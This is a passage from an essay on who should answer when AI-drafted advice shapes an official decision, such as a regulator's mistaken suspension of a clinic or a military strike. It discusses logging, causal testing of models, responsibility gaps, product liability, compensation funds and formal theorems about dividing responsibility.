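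The method works much better on software than on people, because a preserved model can draft the same report hundreds of times. In one version of the clinic case, a colleague saw the inspector type that the owner was a troublemaker. Suppose the regulator reran the notes 100 times with that remark and 100 times without it, and the word "danger" appeared in 80 drafts with it and 20 without. By Tian and Pearl's formula, the chance that the word in the real draft depended on the remark would be at least 75 percent, allowing for some sampling error, and a civil court could act on that. The clinic would still have to show that the word changed the head's decision, but it would have proved that the word depended on the remark, which now seems hopeless to prove.

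### Why not do this with air strikes?

A trial of this kind would be hard to justify for live attacks. A force that randomly hid available information from its commander would undermine its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Families could die if the hidden output was a warning that they were living in the warehouse, and the force's own soldiers could die if it was a correct report of a rocket launcher. A regulator, by contrast, can reverse a suspension and stop the trial if one half is clearly doing worse.

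Armed forces could run the trial in exercises instead, using old target files and showing the software's recommendation to only some of the staff. They could include files with outdated entries and count how many of those entries each group catches. Staff may behave differently when nobody's life is at stake, so the results would be only a rough guide to real operations.

As an extra precaution in live operations, a force could also send a random sample of nominated targets, say one in ten, to a second team that has not seen the software's output. This would show how often the nominations were wrong, but not how strongly they influenced the commander. At a minimum, the Pentagon could record and disclose which strikes used AI recommendations. That would allow the comparison that Shabibi could not make in Somalia.

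### Would officials keep honest records?

A log cannot prove that an adviser influenced a decision, because it shows what appeared on a screen, which may not be what persuaded the person looking at it. But a log can rule out direct influence. If the head signed at 10:05 and first opened the model's output at 10:40, the output had no direct effect on her decision. If she had it open for only four seconds, she can hardly have weighed its reasons, though she may have seen its conclusion.

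Officials often object that people give less frank advice when they know it will be kept. An inspector who has to record a first impression may write something bland, and a lawyer may telephone instead of writing. There is less evidence for this than officials tend to suggest. Researchers at University College London who studied Britain's Freedom of Information Act in 2010 found little sign that it had made advice less candid, though such a change is hard to detect. The objection is also mainly to publication, so a regulator could meet much of it by sealing the notes for a few years and letting only a court or an inspectorate open them.

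Keeping a log may make software's users less frank, though it does not have that effect on the software. People ask a language model naive questions that they would not ask a colleague, and some would switch to a private phone if their employer saved every prompt. The U.S. Army warned that AI tools can be used "to circumvent records management protocols".

Officials can also leave unwelcome advice in draft. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed money back from welfare recipients by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the legislation did not support averaging income in this way. The department never had the advice finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year. In its 2023 report, a royal commission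 criticised the practice of leaving unwelcome legal advice in draft.

But the draft survived, and the commission could establish who had received it and when. A record-keeping rule should therefore cover drafts that an adviser has sent to someone, and should require a department that leaves legal advice unfinished to record why. The rule would not cover unfavourable advice that officials asked a lawyer to give by telephone. A determined official can evade almost any duty to make records. But most of the gaps in Birmingham and at the clinic came from habit, and saving sessions by default would have prevented some of them.

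### Is a trace enough?

Better records might give officials a new excuse. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Filler distinguishes traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, a moral and legal condition in which a human being has to answer for what happened. He fears that confidence scores and procedural checks will work as a "moral car wash", letting commanders feel that a process authorised the violence and that they did not choose it.

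Filler argues that the commander must answer for a decision whether or not the record is complete, and that any gap in accountability comes from an institution's choices, not from the technology. He does not oppose keeping records. He points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that software may leave a fuller record than people do of the information behind a decision.

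This argument is persuasive about the person who gives the order but less so about advisers, since no doctrine of command can supply the evidence needed to convict a targeting officer who lied about the warehouse. Filler's definition of traceability also covers only how a system reached its output, so a force could meet it fully and still not know how the output affected the commander's judgement.

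Du and Chen's results also support his distinction. When they kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in about 70 percent of cases. Similarly, a complete log of the inspector's session might prove that the model introduced the word "danger", but whether the inspector was at fault for leaving it in would depend on what the regulator had told inspectors to check.

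## Who should answer when no one's contribution can be proved?

The clinic's regulator has no log of the inspector's session, but somebody still has to decide who is to blame for the mistaken suspension, who should pay for the damage and who should make a repeat less likely. These can be different people, and much of the dispute over who should answer comes from assuming that they must be the same person.

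### Many hands and missing culprits

This difficulty predates the software. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual solutions, holding the people at the top responsible for everything or holding the whole group responsible. He preferred to ask what each official had caused, and whether that official had acted knowingly and freely.

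The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people cannot be responsible for a machine they can neither predict nor control, and that they can do neither with a machine that keeps learning while in use. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

A system can cause this problem even if it does not learn while in use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that an ordinary bureaucracy can cause it too. They distinguish four gaps, all of which could appear in the clinic case.

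| Gap | What is missing | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | The inspector may have had no reason to distrust the draft |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own reasons to each other | The inspector cannot say where the judgement of danger came from |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation to citizens | The regulator cannot tell the owner what shaped the finding |
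| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm and act on it | Nobody treated saving the sessions as their job |

When no one's contribution can be proved, an outsider cannot tell whether anyone was at fault. Perhaps the inspector carelessly kept the model's wording and the evidence is gone, or perhaps everyone took reasonable care and no one is at fault. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that writers on joint action are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. Since nobody knows which situation the clinic is in, a rule about who answers has to be tolerable in both.

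### The person who signed

The simplest rule is that the head answers for the decision, whoever influenced her, because she accepted the power to make it when she took the post. The rule also gives her a reason to ask her advisers how they reached their views before she decides, since she knows she will have to answer for a mistake.

When an automated system fails, the blame can wrongly fall on a human operator who had little control over it. Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. According to MIT Technology Review, Elish found this pattern in several case studies of highly automated systems.

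Someone in a crumple zone may really have been careless. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and also faulted Uber's weak safety oversight. The driver deserved some blame, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors never charged Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family within days of her death.

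In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a ship's defences fire at 1,000 targets in five seconds. She formally approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them, and Simpson thinks holding her liable would be exploitative.

He then extends the argument to headquarters. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go with a move that expert commentators took for a mistake. Simpson expects military software to recommend equally strange plans, some of them brilliant. Such a plan contradicts everything a commander was taught, so she cannot assess it on its merits and can only go by the system's general record. The people who tested and authorised the system are responsible for that record, so he concludes that most of the responsibility moves to them.

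This argument is convincing for the button but much less so for the clinic, where the head had time and faced an ordinary question about what the inspector had seen. Nothing suggests that anyone had tested the model on clinics, so she had no track record to rely on.

Making the signatory answer can also be too lenient. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that their doing so often ends the search for others responsible too early. The rule therefore tends to be harsh on a junior operator and easy on a minister. It works better if the signatory always owes an explanation and a correction, and owes more only for what she controlled. The head controlled which questions she asked, but not the inspector's wording.

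### The institution that employed them

In Cassidy v Ministry of Health (1951), a man went into an English hospital to be treated for two stiff fingers and left with four stiff fingers and a useless hand. He could not show whether the surgeon, a junior doctor or the nurses had been careless. The Court of Appeal held that he did not have to, because the hospital employed all of them and had not explained how the injury could have happened without negligence.

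That reasoning suits untraceable advice well, and States already answer for their armed forces on a similar basis. An institution has money and can change its own procedures. But English law does not extend the idea to everyone a regulator harms. In 1998 a health authority closed a nursing home run by a couple named Jain, using an emergency order it had obtained without telling them. A tribunal later found no good reason for the order, but by then the business was ruined. The House of Lords held in 2009 that the authority owed the owners no duty of care, because its powers existed to protect the residents. The British government later settled the couple's human rights claim. The Lords' ruling would be an obstacle for the clinic's owner too. The patients' position is less clear, since the power exists for their benefit.

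The usual complaint about making institutions pay is that it deters nobody, because taxpayers fund the compensation and the staff who made the mistake carry on as before. Thompson accepts that organisations should face legal and financial sanctions, but he objects to stopping there, because then either every member is equally to blame or every member is excused. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for reporting that "information was not shared" without naming who had failed to share it. Readers therefore could not tell whose job needed to change.

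He proposes investigating individual mistakes as far as possible and then appointing named overseers, who monitor how the organisation works and have the independence to change it. If the same failure happens again, the overseer answers for leaving the structure unchanged, even if many people contributed to the harm. He admits that this means "creating more hands", though with better-defined duties.

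Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, formalize a similar idea. In their model, you are responsible for a bad outcome only if you could have guaranteed its prevention whatever the others did. If nobody could have, they ask who could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible. For example, if a conference paper goes unreviewed, the assigned reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned a reviewer, no reviewer is responsible, and the chair is responsible for that. Jiang and Naumov prove that if everyone acts once, in a fixed order and knowing all the earlier choices, somebody is always responsible at some level.

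The proof does not cover staff at a regulator, because they act many times and do not see each other's prompts. The chair is still much like the official who introduced the model at the clinic's regulator without arranging for anyone to save the sessions.

Having people decide in turn does not always help at the first level. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, neither is responsible by the paper's definition, because neither could have saved the prisoner alone. A regulator that required two officials to agree before it reopened a clinic would have the same problem.

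### The company that made the model

A developer knows its system better than any customer does and can correct a fault for all of them at once. In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 on product liability makes such companies easier to sue. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability does not depend on fault. An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive helps with the proof:

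1. If the claimant shows enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
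4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each presumption, but it cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else also contributed. A developer, for example, could not subtract a share for the head's failure to check.

These rules would help the clinic less than they seem to. The developer retired the model before the rules took effect. Even a newer model could have caused the harm only through an official's decision, and the difficulty of proving what persuaded her is not technical. The directive also allows only individuals to claim compensation, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company that owned a clinic could not recover its lost income.

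Courts have also yet to decide whether misleading text can make the software that generated it a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader injured after following an Austrian newspaper column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when the author had meant minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive likewise says that information is not a product. A developer would argue that a misleading paragraph is information, and a claimant would reply that the software is a product that did not work.

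A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sued over somebody's fault by presuming, in some cases, that the fault had led to the system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Its preamble excluded harm from a human decision where the AI had only given advice, on the ground that such harm can be traced back to the person. The directive would therefore not have helped in the clinic case, where nobody can trace the harm that way.

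Military suppliers in the United States have much stronger protection. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a Marine helicopter co-pilot had survived a crash into the sea and then drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The US Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
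- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that judges would otherwise second-guess military choices about design, and that contractors would pass the cost back to the government.

An officer can see on a drawing which way a hatch opens, but not that a model will classify a school as a barracks, so a supplier of such software may struggle to meet the first condition. But another American defence requires no specifications. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Families sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claims in 1992, holding that the bar on suing the government over combat also protected the contractors.

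Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, thinks it is not entirely fair to hold builders accountable for an error that nobody knew about. That is a good reason not to blame them but a weaker reason not to make them pay, since product liability spreads the cost of accidents without blaming anyone.

### Advisers who answer for their own advice

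In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and then stood by it. The lawyers had put their names to the brief, so the judge did not have to establish how the program had produced the citations or whether they had influenced anyone.

The same rule would remove much of the uncertainty about the inspector, who signed the finding of danger. A disciplinary panel could check that finding against the evidence from the visit, as the head could have done before she signed. Under this approach, each adviser answers for the care they took in preparing their advice, and nobody has to prove how the advice affected the decision.

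Advisers may start protecting themselves if they fear punishment. For example, an inspector who expects to be punished for a false alarm may play down the next unlocked drug cupboard. A panel can limit this by judging the inspector on what they knew at the time and by treating a missed danger as seriously as a false alarm.

The rule still leaves a limit on what advisers owe, because carelessness in a report does not prove that the report caused the patients' injuries. American law has one exception to the need for such proof. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court held both men liable unless one of them could prove that the shot was not his. This was fair because both had been careless. It would be unfair to an adviser who had done nothing wrong,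 so a court could apply it to the inspector and the lawyer only after finding each of them at fault.

If someone is at fault but the evidence is missing, rewarding candour may also help. *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design* (van Hees) proposes studying procedures that would bring out the truth about who was responsible when evidence costs too much to gather. In aviation, for example, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A regulator could offer similar terms to staff who disclose within days that a model wrote part of a finding.

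### Paying when nobody is to blame

In Simpson's view, some person or body is always responsible for what an authorised system does, but it is possible that nobody deserves blame, even when an innocent person dies. If he is right, a rule that pays victims only when someone is found blameworthy will sometimes leave them with nothing.

Injured people can be compensated without anyone being found at fault. New Zealand has done this for accidental injuries since 1974, and in exchange it bars most lawsuits over them. The United States pays people injured by vaccines from a fund financed by a small tax on vaccines. If a listed injury appears within a listed time after the dose, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it. A legislature could treat mistaken suspensions of treatment in the same way. A patient would have to show that losing treatment had caused harm, but not why the head had signed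 the suspension.

States sometimes pay on similar terms after an attack. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on the airliner, without admitting it had broken the law. But such payments are usually voluntary, so the families at Minab cannot count on one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against what they call legal solutionism, the belief that changing liability rules is enough. They worry that people who can avoid blame have less reason to strive for safety. A fund could make that worse if it replaced the investigation, but it can pay within weeks while a panel takes a year to look for carelessness.

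A badly designed fund could also distort the regulator's decisions. If the regulator had to pay for every clinic it wrongly closed and for none that it wrongly left open, it would close too few. Either it should pay for both kinds of mistake, or the money should come from outside its budget.

### What two theorems rule out

Every answer has drawbacks. Braham and van Hees prove in *Voids or Fragmentation* that even procedures that always allocate responsibility clearly and equally have serious ones. In their account, a person is responsible for a feature of an outcome if they contributed to it, by the NESS test, and had another option that was less likely to contribute to it.

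Two problems can then arise, voids and fragmentation. A void is an outcome, or a feature of one, for which nobody is responsible. In their example, two friends forget to agree on a meeting place and go to different ones, although neither had a better choice. Fragmentation occurs when different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring vote ends in a three-way tie and the chair picks Ben, a social choice theorist. A member who voted for Alice, who works in the same field, is partly responsible for the choice of field but not for the appointment of a man. A member who voted for Charlie, an econometrician, is partly responsible for the appointment of a man but not for the choice of field.

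Under the theorem, a procedure that can never produce a void or fragmentation must have a dictator, one person who can force any outcome whatever the others do. Braham and van Hees reject dictators and voids, so they accept fragmentation. An institution can accept it fairly comfortably when its people have different jobs. The inspector answers for the facts and the lawyer for the law, and nothing is gained by insisting that they answer for the same thing. An institution can also reject the assumption that only individuals bear responsibility, and hold the regulator itself responsible where there would otherwise be a void.

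The head of the regulator is a dictator in this technical sense, because she can suspend the licence or leave it in place whatever her advisers recommend. The theorem therefore does not show that the clinic case must contain a gap. By design, it also excludes people's influence on one another, which is most of the power advisers have. It is more informative about a licensing panel whose members vote.

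Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, reach a bleaker result about people and AI agents that keep responding to each other. They make four demands of any allocation of responsibility:

- Only those who causally contributed to an outcome may bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one share must be more than trivial.
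- The shares must add up to 100 percent.

In their model, these demands conflict once the AI agents' autonomy passes a threshold of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants in the smallest loop that includes both people and AI. They score an agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, both measured from 0 to 1. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If every AI agent in that loop scores at least 0.7, no participant can foresee more than 30 percent, so the three shares of responsibility total at most 90 percent and at least a tenth belongs to no one. Audits cannot remove this shortfall unless they make the agents less autonomous.

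The result requires a feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga exempt officials who review a system's output when the system does not respond to them within the same decision. This exemption covers the head who reads a finished recommendation. An inspector who prompts a model, corrects the draft and prompts it again is in a loop of two, with a threshold of 0.5. But if the inspector would have approved four-fifths of what the model did, the model's autonomy score cannot exceed 0.2, which is below the threshold.

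An institution can also refuse the demands. Product liability does not apply the limit on foresight, since a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect it had not foreseen. Many legal systems let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, so responsibility does not have to be divided among them. The limit on foresight is also mathematically questionable. An overcrowded ward may be almost certain to run out of beds, and everyone there can foresee it, even if its staff and software are unpredictable. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, so the tests show that the formulas agree with each other but provide no evidence about real offices.

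Both theorems also assume that somebody knows who did what before responsibility is divided, but the clinic's panel doesn't have that information.

### Dividing the work in the clinic case

The answers conflict much less once blame, repair and prevention are separate.

| Who answers | Blame | Repair | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | If she ignored a warning or asked nothing | Explains the decision and restores the licence | Asks advisers how they reached their views |
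| The regulator | Public criticism if its procedures were careless | Pays the patients | Saves sessions and appoints an overseer |
| The developer | If it hid a known fault | Probably owes nothing on these facts | Corrects the fault for all customers |
| The inspector and the lawyer | If their own work was careless | Tell the inquiry what they remember | Record a judgement before they see the model's |
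| Nobody culpable | None | A fund or the regulator pays anyway | The inquiry still looks for the cause |

Repairing the harm should come first, and the regulator is best placed to do it because it chose the advisers and the software. It can also pay without waiting for anyone to reconstruct a lost session. Where the law does not already require this, as it may not in England, the legislature would have to require it.

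Blame has to be based on evidence about each person's own work. The inspector is at fault if the visit produced nothing to support the finding. But if the regulator had told inspectors to accept the model's ratings, the person who gave that instruction is more to blame. The lawyer was probably entitled to rely on the report unless something in the file contradicted it. If the panel finds that all of them took reasonable care, it should say so and blame nobody. The owner may find that hard to accept, but punishing the head to satisfy the owner would mean blaming someone who had taken reasonable care.

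The official who introduced the model has the weakest excuse. Thompson argues that competent officials should anticipate common patterns of fault, even if they could not have predicted the particular mistake. After Birmingham, a regulator can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen staff pasting a model's text into a report and keeping no record. The official can therefore answer for the inability to identify who influenced the suspension, even if they had no influence on it themselves.
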